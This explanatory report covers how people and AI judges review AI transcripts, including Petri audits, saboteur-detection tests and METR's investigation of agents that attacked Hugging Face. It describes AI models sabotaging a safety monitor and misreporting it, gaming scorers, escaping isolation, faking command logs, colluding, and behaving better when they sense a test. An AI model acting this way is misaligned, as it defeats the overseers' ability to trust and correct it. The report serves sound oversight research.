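If reviewers missed 12% of the bad transcripts in the queue, the company would confirm 79 of its 100 bad transcripts, and if they missed 30%, it would confirm 63.

A reviewer might miss more because she can no longer tell good from bad as well, or because she demands stronger evidence before she reports anything. Signal detection theory measures the two separately:

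$$d' = z(\text{hits}) - z(\text{false alarms}), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(\text{hits}) + z(\text{false alarms})\big]$$

Here $z$ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher $d'$ means that she separates the two kinds of case better, and a higher $c$ means that she needs more evidence to report one. The radiologists' false alarm rate was 27% in the session and 20% in the clinic. Their pooled rates give a $c$ of −0.28 in the session and +0.16 in the clinic, so they needed more evidence in the clinic. Their $d'$ was also lower in the clinic, at 1.37 compared with 1.79 in the session, but this drop is uncertain because the difference in false alarm rates wasn't statistically significant.

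*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one ($c$) shifted strongly towards "nothing there" (Hedges' g of 1.80), while their ability to tell targets from non-targets ($d'$) showed no reliable change. The data did not show that professionals were less affected than novices. The smallest studies reported the largest shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average. Some experiments find no effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, for example, reports no rise in misses even among novices, perhaps because the task was easy.

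Feedback made the threshold shift larger. People who learn after every case whether they were right are mostly told that nothing was there, so they come to expect nothing. Alignment reviewers seldom get such feedback, so their threshold may shift less, or even in the opposite direction. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback and, as one category became rarer, stretched it to include milder examples. A reviewer who sees hardly any deception might similarly begin to call careless wording deceptive.

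All of this evidence comes from images. Reviewers may miss somewhat fewer problems in transcripts, because they can search for particular commands and reread suspicious passages. But the rarity of problems still affects how they interpret any ambiguous evidence, such as a closing message that might be a lie or a mistake.

#### Fatigue

Long stretches of uneventful monitoring also make people less attentive. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps within the first half hour. Margondai and colleagues cite more recent research that finds the same decline when people monitor systems that rarely fail.

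Fatigue probably doesn't explain the mammography result. The radiologists read the 100 cases in the high-prevalence session over about three hours, which should have tired them, yet they missed fewer cancers there than in the clinic. We have no comparable measurements for transcript review, but a company could easily test for fatigue by shuffling its queue and comparing how often reviewers confirm a flag early and late in a shift.

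#### What the judge leaves out of the queue

The ten bad transcripts that never reach a reviewer are probably not a random selection. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested AI judges on clinical notes with and without a fact removed. At its best cut-off, the strongest scored judge among eight designs flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, which is hardly better than chance. The same design detected 51.3% of wrong statements in a separate set of medical texts, at a 10% false-alarm rate. According to the researchers, omissions are harder to detect because they leave nothing in the text for the judge to point at.

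A coding agent also makes an omission when its closing message doesn't mention a deleted test. In the study by Biro and colleagues, physicians caught between a quarter and a third of omissions and about the same share of factual errors. People may therefore be relatively better than an AI judge at noticing what is missing, but only in transcripts they read. A judge does better if it first lists the facts in the source and then looks for each one. A judge prompted this way found 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones.

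### Output that persuades without being right

A careful reviewer can also reach the wrong conclusion because the output is convincing. Training a model on human approval rewards whatever wins approval, including arguments that are hard to fault but wrong.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on reading questions and programming problems with rewards based on human preferences, then gave people a few minutes per item to judge the answers. The training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers more often after the training, by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. The models are now old, and the time limits were tight.

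In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had a related fault: it flattered users too much. The company later wrote that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Because the model was flattering the public, this case doesn't show that it could mislead a trained reviewer about its own work.

Chanda and colleagues have more direct evidence on professionals. They asked physicians to judge whether each of CORA's sources supported its answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was right. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support in the sources, but in only 8 of 23 if they saw some. When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians corrected their answer in 77% of cases if they saw some support, compared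 with 34% if they saw none.

Because the researchers didn't assign good-looking citations at random, the wrong answers that seemed well supported may simply have been more plausible, and the physicians might have accepted them without any citation. The numbers are also small. Citations were still a fairly good guide overall, since CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most physicians saw support and on 65.8% of the others. Trusting answers that seem supported is therefore a sensible rule, but it fails when a wrong answer seems well supported.

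In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The experts in this study were the persuaders, so the result is evidence that AI can argue very well, but it doesn't measure how well a trained audience resists. Reviewers also have a different task from potential donors. They can open the log and check whether an agent deleted a file, however well the agent explains itself. Persuasion studies are most relevant when reviewers have no time to open the log, or when they can't settle the question from the log, such as whether a deletion was an honest misunderstanding.

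### Loss of skill

Reviewers who routinely work with AI may become worse at working without it. The most discussed evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Margondai and colleagues describe. Experienced endoscopists at several centres found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI assistance, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI afterwards.

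The study was observational, and critics have raised serious objections:

- The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find.
- The researchers did not report how long the endoscopists spent on the examination.
- Only 19 endoscopists took part.
- The number of adenomas found per procedure and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

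Evidence from older technologies is mixed. Pilots who fly with automation keep their manual skills fairly well but get worse at diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next, while pupils who use calculators get better at solving problems. Reviewing an agent's transcript is more like diagnosing a failure than doing arithmetic, so the aviation results are probably the better comparison, but they don't show how fast a reviewer's skill would decline.

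Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves people with the hardest tasks and removes the routine work that kept them in practice. In the invented company, the judge clears 97,912 transcripts and the reviewers see only the suspicious ones, so a new reviewer might work for months without learning what an ordinary transcript looks like. Margondai and colleagues recommend scheduled practice without AI, modeled on pilots' recurrent training in manual flying.

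### Responsibility without power

Some reviewers notice errors but can't do much about them. An organisation may expect a reviewer to approve hundreds of decisions a day, give her no way to stop the process, and hold her responsible when something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the reviewer takes the blame and so protects the system's reputation.

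Ben Green examined 41 government policies that require human oversight of algorithms. As Margondai and colleagues recount, he concluded in 2022 that people largely can't perform the oversight these policies demand. He argued that the policies can do harm, because a nominal human check makes a flawed system look legitimate and gives people a false sense of security. He proposed that institutions should instead have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works.

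Later scholars have applied this criticism to Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 also requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

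These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reports that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 covers high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and would not normally govern a laboratory's own review of a coding agent's transcripts.

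The law addresses part of Green's criticism, since it requires human overseers to have authority and competence as well as be present. But being aware of automation bias doesn't eliminate it. The physicians in Pakistan still showed it after spending 20 hours learning about AI's weaknesses. A provider could also comply with the law by supplying a stop button and good documentation, without measuring how many errors the overseers catch. Margondai and colleagues want regulators to set performance standards instead, such as a minimum detection rate.

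Expert reviewers at AI laboratories can also notice a problem but lack the authority to stop a release. Before the flattering GPT-4o update came out, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because its other tests and the reactions of trial users were favourable, and later called this the wrong decision.

### Do better working conditions help?

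Defenders of human review reply that most of these failures come from bad working conditions, and that reviewers would do much better if employers measured their performance, gave them enough time and let them stop a process. This is plausible, but the evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

Evidence is mixed on whether more time helps reviewers catch errors. The pathology experts gave up correct judgements at about the same rate, 7%, with and without time pressure, although their errors seemed to be larger under pressure. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* argues that overburdened people rely too much on the AI's proposal. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews attempts to reduce misses of rare targets in visual search, where making people respond more slowly had no effect. Caruso and colleagues cite another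 experiment in which a forced delay did help. Extra time presumably helps most when reviewers can use it to investigate, for example by opening the project's history to see whether the test was really out of date.

**Training and warnings.** The trial in Pakistan had no untrained group, so its course may have helped somewhat. In a simulation with 20 radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that more advanced training strongly protected readers from misleading AI estimates, but the sample was very small. Warnings about individual cases look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* randomised 72 physicians trained in AI, who all received chatbot advice that was wrong in three of six cases. One group also saw the chatbot's general accuracy and a traffic-light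 rating of each recommendation, averaged across three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The method depends on the three models detecting the error, so it would help least with errors that all models share.

A manager can measure reviewers' detection rate by putting transcripts with known misconduct into the queue and counting how many they catch. Evans and colleagues suggested that hospitals use their method this way. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted transcripts, their true detection rate is probably between 56% and 81%, which is far more than most organisations know about their reviewers. This works well as an audit of the reviewers, but it doesn't test the judge. The ten transcripts that the judge missed are among 97,912, and a random sample of 500 would have about a 5% chance of including any of them.

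Planted cases do less to improve detection. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they did not raise it above what two screeners achieve without them. In the visual search experiments, only one of seven remedies helped. People searched for frequent targets in short bursts, with feedback, before returning to the rare ones. This also raised false alarms, but that may be a good trade for the company, since a false alarm leads to a second look and a miss may leave an agent's sabotage undiscovered. A second reviewer who reads the queue independently would double the 174 hours. If each reviewer missed 30% of the real cases and their errors were unrelated, together they would miss 9%, but shared errors would raise that figure.

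The safety report notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability, but these trials all ended when the participant gave an answer. None of them compared reviewers who could halt a process with reviewers who couldn't. The power to halt might make reviewers read more closely, because their verdict would count. It might also make them hesitate over an ambiguous transcript, because a mistaken halt would be expensive and everyone would know who ordered it.

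## How do laboratories and outside evaluators divide the work today?

In a typical alignment audit, people decide what to look for, AI models run and score the tests, and people read a small selection of the results. The best-documented example is Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released publicly in October 2025. Most of the evidence on how well such audits work comes from the laboratories, though outsiders have begun to check some of it.

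### An audit with Petri, step by step

People begin by writing scenarios, called seed instructions. The writer decides which behaviour to test for and how to tempt the model. In one example from Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an AI system reviews a complex hospital case, and its files include a memo revealing that administrators will shut down systems that favour expensive treatments, and a settings file that would let the AI switch off the monitoring. Anthropic found that models were good at producing variations on a scenario but poor at inventing realistic ones from scratch, so an audit may never test for a kind of misconduct that nobody thought of.

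An auditor model then turns the scenario into a conversation with the model being tested, called the target. It writes the target's standing instructions, plays the user, and makes up the results when the target runs a command or opens a file. It can return to an earlier point and try a different approach. People choose the auditor and its general instructions, but nobody reads its messages before they are sent to the target.

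An auditor model's mistakes can therefore spoil a test without anyone noticing. Some of Anthropic's scenarios tested whether a target model would report wrongdoing unprompted. The auditor sometimes asked, "Are there any authorities that should know?", so the test instead measured whether the target would report wrongdoing after a hint. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the auditor, it confused its role with the target's about 10% of the time.

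Next, a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 scales, such as deception of the user, self-preservation and a catch-all for misaligned behaviour. The judge has to quote the relevant passages before interpreting them, which made it invent fewer details. People write the scales, but they see how the judge applied them to a transcript only if they open that transcript.

Finally, researchers sort the transcripts by score and read the worst ones. They decide whether the target did something wrong, the scenario was absurd, or the judge misread the transcript. Nobody reads the rest unless the team also takes a representative sample, which Anthropic recommends.

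Reading transcripts can reveal things that the scores don't. After reading one model's, the researchers suspected that it sometimes reported wrongdoing because the story seemed to call for it. They wrote new scenarios in which nothing was wrong, including one where a company quietly dumped clean water into the ocean, which was harmless according to the files. Some models still tried to report the company.

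### The pilot and the checks on its judge

Anthropic's pilot ran 111 scenarios on 14 target models. Five models took turns as auditor and as judge, which produced 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores for each target. The pilot produced 7,770 transcripts in all.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 had the best results, and Anthropic put its own model slightly ahead on the overall score for misaligned behaviour. Two of the five judges were Claude models, and Anthropic had written the judging instructions with one of them in mind. Sonnet 4.5 also tended to speculate about whether it was being tested, which may have improved its behaviour. Its slight lead over GPT-5 therefore means little, but larger differences are more informative, such as the higher rates of deceiving users in Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2.

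When a judge scored a transcript twice, the rank correlation between its two sets of scores was typically 0.75 to 0.85, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than the other judges did, but agreed more closely with them on the other models tested. OpenAI's o4-mini gave mostly 1s and 10s and underrated worrying transcripts, so Anthropic advises against using it as the only judge.

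These checks compare AI judges with themselves and with one another, so they don't show how often an expert would agree with them. Anthropic tells users to calibrate the judge on transcripts they reviewed themselves. It also warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because a model's average score depends on how many of the scenarios encourage misbehavior.

### More realistic tests and a new owner

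A target that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), researchers rewrote the scenarios by hand and added a model that checks each of the auditor's messages and returns any that seem implausible for rewriting. Together, these changes reduced the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of the test by a median of 47.3%. The researchers focused on cases where a target said it was being tested, and they have no firm evidence on how much unspoken suspicion fell.

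More realism also made lower scores harder to interpret. The researchers had made the opportunities for misconduct less obvious, and some target models missed them. A lower score could therefore mean that a model had recognized an opportunity and not taken it, or that it had not recognized one at all.

The auditor can also use material from real deployments, such as standing instructions, tool definitions and code. When Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave it this material in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, their measure of how hard the audits were to tell from real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, while the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. The second result is mildly reassuring about earlier findings on reward hacking, but the audits were still fairly easy to recognise.

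In May 2026, Anthropic transferred development of Petri, its AI testing tool, to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that specialises in AI evaluation (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic said it wanted people to see Petri's results as neutral and credible. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool is now a collaboration with a team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and has more than 170 scenarios and 38 scales. The handover gives outsiders control of the tool, but a laboratory that audits its own model still chooses the scenarios, runs the audit and decides what to publish.

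### Testing the auditors

Researchers can test an auditor on models with known faults, as with *AuditBench*. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, by Bricken, Wang and colleagues, describes how Anthropic tested three kinds of auditing agent this way in 2025. The first investigated a model with a hidden goal and identified the goal in 13% of attempts, or 42% when another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations. The second wrote behavioural tests that distinguished an altered model from a normal one 88% of the time. The third, which worked much like Petri, found seven of ten planted behaviours. In a real audit, a person would have to check whether each finding was true.

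In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a person and an auditing agent together to see whether Anthropic's usual pre-release audit would detect a model that was openly sabotaging the company.

#### Three saboteurs and two benign models

All five models in the test were based on a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had learned about Anthropic's internal systems. Three were trained as saboteurs. To make their training data, the researchers told a model to sabotage Anthropic's work, collected its responses to real internal requests, and then removed the instruction and the model's private reasoning. Two of the saboteurs were trained on responses from a model told to be subtle, and the third on responses from a model told to do as much damage as possible. One of the first two was also trained on invented documents that described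 why Claude had turned against the company. The remaining two models had no training in sabotage.

Petri ran with the same settings as in a real audit, with about 700 scenarios and 2,100 transcripts. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which of the five models were saboteurs. He classified all of them correctly, giving each saboteur a greater than 97% chance of trying to sabotage the company and each benign model less than 50%.

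Some of the evidence was blatant. When a user asked one saboteur model to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing, the model made the functions that load the monitor's warning patterns return empty lists. The monitor then ran without crashing but detected nothing, and the model reported that it had "simplified the risk detector".

#### What the human added

The auditing agent alone would have caught only the most destructive of the three saboteurs. Its overall reports did not identify the other two, whose average scores were no worse than those of the benign models. The agent had provoked sabotage from both, and its scores and summaries for individual transcripts were nearly always right, but it lost the evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts into one report.

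An average can hide a few serious cases. Suppose 2,100 transcripts average 3 out of 10, and ten of them rise to 10 because the model commits sabotage. The average increases by only 0.03. Bowman found most of the evidence by opening the highest-scoring transcripts, including those that scored high for bizarre behaviour.

He therefore decided what to read and judged that a few terrible transcripts mattered more than the average. It isn't clear that this requires a person. A second model told to examine the 50 worst transcripts might have found the same evidence, but the researchers didn't test that.

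Bowman also had only about 24 minutes per model, so he depended on the agent to find the right transcripts. He missed some evidence, such as one saboteur continuing the prompt "The next time I'm deployed" with a plan to insert "vulnerabilities and backdoors".

#### Why the conclusion is narrow

Catching all three saboteurs is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 37%, and even that figure assumes they were a random sample of saboteurs. The researchers built all three from the same model and didn't train any of them to hide from an audit, so the sample wasn't random.

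The test was easier than a real audit in some ways. The saboteurs also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the agent more chances to catch them. They sometimes stated their intentions in their reasoning, perhaps because of how the researchers had trained them. The test was harder in another way, because the benign models misbehaved more often than Anthropic's released models do. The scores alone would have been enough to distinguish all three saboteurs from the released Sonnet 4.5.

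A model that does slightly poor work on purpose would be much harder to catch, since each bad answer could be an honest mistake. An auditor would have to compare its average performance across many tasks, and Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their agents do this effectively. A sabotaging model might also behave well whenever a task looks like an evaluation. The test supports the claim that Anthropic's audit can detect open sabotage, but it doesn't show that the company's released models are free of hidden sabotage.

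### From audit results to a release decision

Developers publish their main safety findings in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. According to Anthropic, Petri has been part of its alignment assessment for every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The company's account of the January test suggests that the agent supplies scores and a report, while a researcher reads selected transcripts and can overrule the average scores.

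The results then become evidence in a broader argument about risk. Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, for example, cites the audits as a reason to think its current models are unlikely to sabotage the company. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI call the final verdict an overall safety assessment. This assessment may be a formal argument, a collection of evidence or one person's judgement. No formula converts a Petri score, an expert's impression and an outsider's report into a probability of harm, so someone has to decide how much weight to give each.

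Outside reviewers may also decline to give a verdict. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the evaluation company Apollo Research found no extreme misalignment in early tests. But the model's output mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little from the results, and it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic released the model based on its other evidence. A reader who sees "tested by Apollo" in a summary could easily mistake this for approval.

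Outside tests are also less independent when they use the developer's methods. UK AISI used an early version of Anthropic's tool Petri to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. UK AISI can choose its own scenarios and AI judge. But if the model being tested can tell that Petri's environment is simulated, Anthropic and UK AISI may both get the same misleadingly good result.

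### When AI does the alignment research

Anthropic has also tested whether models can repair alignment failures as well as find them. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems, including deception, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and reward hacking. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on small models and shared their results.

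Success meant closing the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score on three to five public tests. The agents' best method beat the untrained model on all ten problems, including on another test the agents never saw. The methods also worked on larger models.

People chose and validated the tests, but they didn't grade the results. A separate program ran the tests, some of which used a language model to score the answers. The rules excluded methods that damaged the trained model's general abilities or copied answers from a stronger model. Claude Opus 4.8 read the agents' code to enforce the rules on training data. Models also ran and scored the final check, a Petri audit.

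#### The comparison with 28 researchers

The human participants were 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety, and 2.5 years on average. They each had up to eight hours, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The agents had two large advantages. They could see their scores and improve their methods, while the researchers submitted each idea once and never saw a result. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, compared with about four human ideas per problem. If every method were equally good and the scores varied only by chance, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of four about 1. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both advantages and don't treat the result as a direct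 comparison.

The size of Claude's lead on deception depends on which figures are compared. Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap and human proposals closed 20%, but the human figure is an average over six researchers, while Claude's is the average of its best results over several runs. When Anthropic compared the best method from each side, Claude's was 20% better.

In a separate experiment, 30 runs began with a researcher's idea and 30 with an idea the agents had chosen. The two groups did about equally well. This is better evidence that the agents don't need a researcher's idea to start from for problems of this kind, though agents in both groups had read the same published research by people.

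#### Who checks the automated researchers?

Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 search about 1,600 of the agents' transcripts for cheating, and it found attempts in 39, or 2.4%. The company is cautiously optimistic that the search caught most of the cheating, because the model's bad intentions still tend to appear in its reasoning. But the agents also ran on Opus 4.8, so they and the monitor may share blind spots. Planting known cases of cheating or having people read a random sample of transcripts would give an estimate of how much the monitor missed.

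Chen and colleagues argue that this kind of research is fairly safe to automate because a test, rather than a fallible person, decides whether a method works. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about tasks without a clear test, such as deciding whether a body of evidence shows that a model is safe. They argue that AI agents could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if none intended sabotage. The study doesn't contradict this, since it covered only problems that people already knew how to measure.

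### Reviewing a record too large to read

The fullest public example of outside review followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into software through a specified flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible, and many agents began looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

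METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside researchers examined a record of more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Two of the researchers were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third was from Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

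#### How they searched

The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read every transcript twelve times, each time looking for a different kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people or agents considering whether to alert a human. It rated each relevant passage from 1 to 5 for importance. Other copies of the model then read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, and wrote reports. The researchers themselves read many messages, as well as selected parts of transcripts.

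GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models whose agents took part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of those agents. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. One agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not clearly identify this as deceptive in its analysis. When the researchers asked another copy of the model to review the case, it suggested that the first analysis might have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

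The first search for deception missed that some agents had learned to fake the record of their own commands, so that a transcript showed one command while another ran. The researchers found examples in follow-up work and designed a new search. It identified 96 transcripts with such fakes, about 7% of the total, but still missed several known cases. All the fakes they found were small experiments, but a more skilful fake might have left no trace.

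The researchers also ran short of time. The analysis came to well over a thousand pages, and they did not manage to read much of the output from several searches. METR says that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the model's mistakes, but that a similar investigation without AI would have been impossible in the time available.

#### How they found out what was missing

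OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the attack on Hugging Face. To check how complete these were, METR drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board and tried to find the transcript each one came from. Fifteen concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages and traced 25%.

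The transcripts therefore covered only a minority of the activity, and METR's draft report warned that its researchers might be missing important events. OpenAI then invited them back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time METR traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action and found the likely author of six more. It concluded that its transcripts came from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. With one message in 100 unattributed, about 5% of the activity could still be missing, so the sample alone doesn't quite support "well over 95%".

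This is the case's best example of what outside reviewers can add. Without reading everything, they discovered that OpenAI's selection was incomplete, and a small random sample led the company to provide much better evidence.

#### What METR could verify

METR checked some matters itself and had to rely on OpenAI for others:

| Question | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|
| Do the transcripts cover most of the agents involved? | METR traced random messages |
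| Are METR's estimated times accurate? | METR compared 20 of them with exact times from OpenAI |
| Are the transcripts complete and unredacted? | OpenAI said they were unredacted, and METR saw no sign otherwise, though most lacked a little activity |
| Does the period from 26 June to 13 July cover the attack? | OpenAI chose the dates, and METR's transcripts support the end date |
| Did OpenAI's safeguards and later fixes work? | Outside the agreed scope |

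OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and it limited the number of direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, the redactions contained nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that its editorial decisions depended partly on whether they would discourage companies from inviting outside evaluators again. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers can't check how much this concern affected the report's emphasis.

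Before the investigation began, METR had called for broader access than it received. According to The Decoder, it had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. It wanted independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it.

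### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators a more permanent role. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

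On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with the White House. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit noted that it is voluntary and has no legal force. An external auditor could have a much narrower job than an embedded evaluator, such as checking once a year whether a company followed its own procedures.

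These pledges and signatures are promises, not evidence that an evaluator has found a problem or changed a decision. How useful embedded evaluators are will depend on the terms of their access. In the Hugging Face case, the researchers had to ask OpenAI for each set of data and were originally due to leave after two days, before they could establish how much was missing. An evaluator who works permanently at a laboratory could draw random samples from the original records, run the models and read transcripts that the company's own judge had cleared. To be a check on the company, the evaluator would also need the right to publish an unfavourable verdict.
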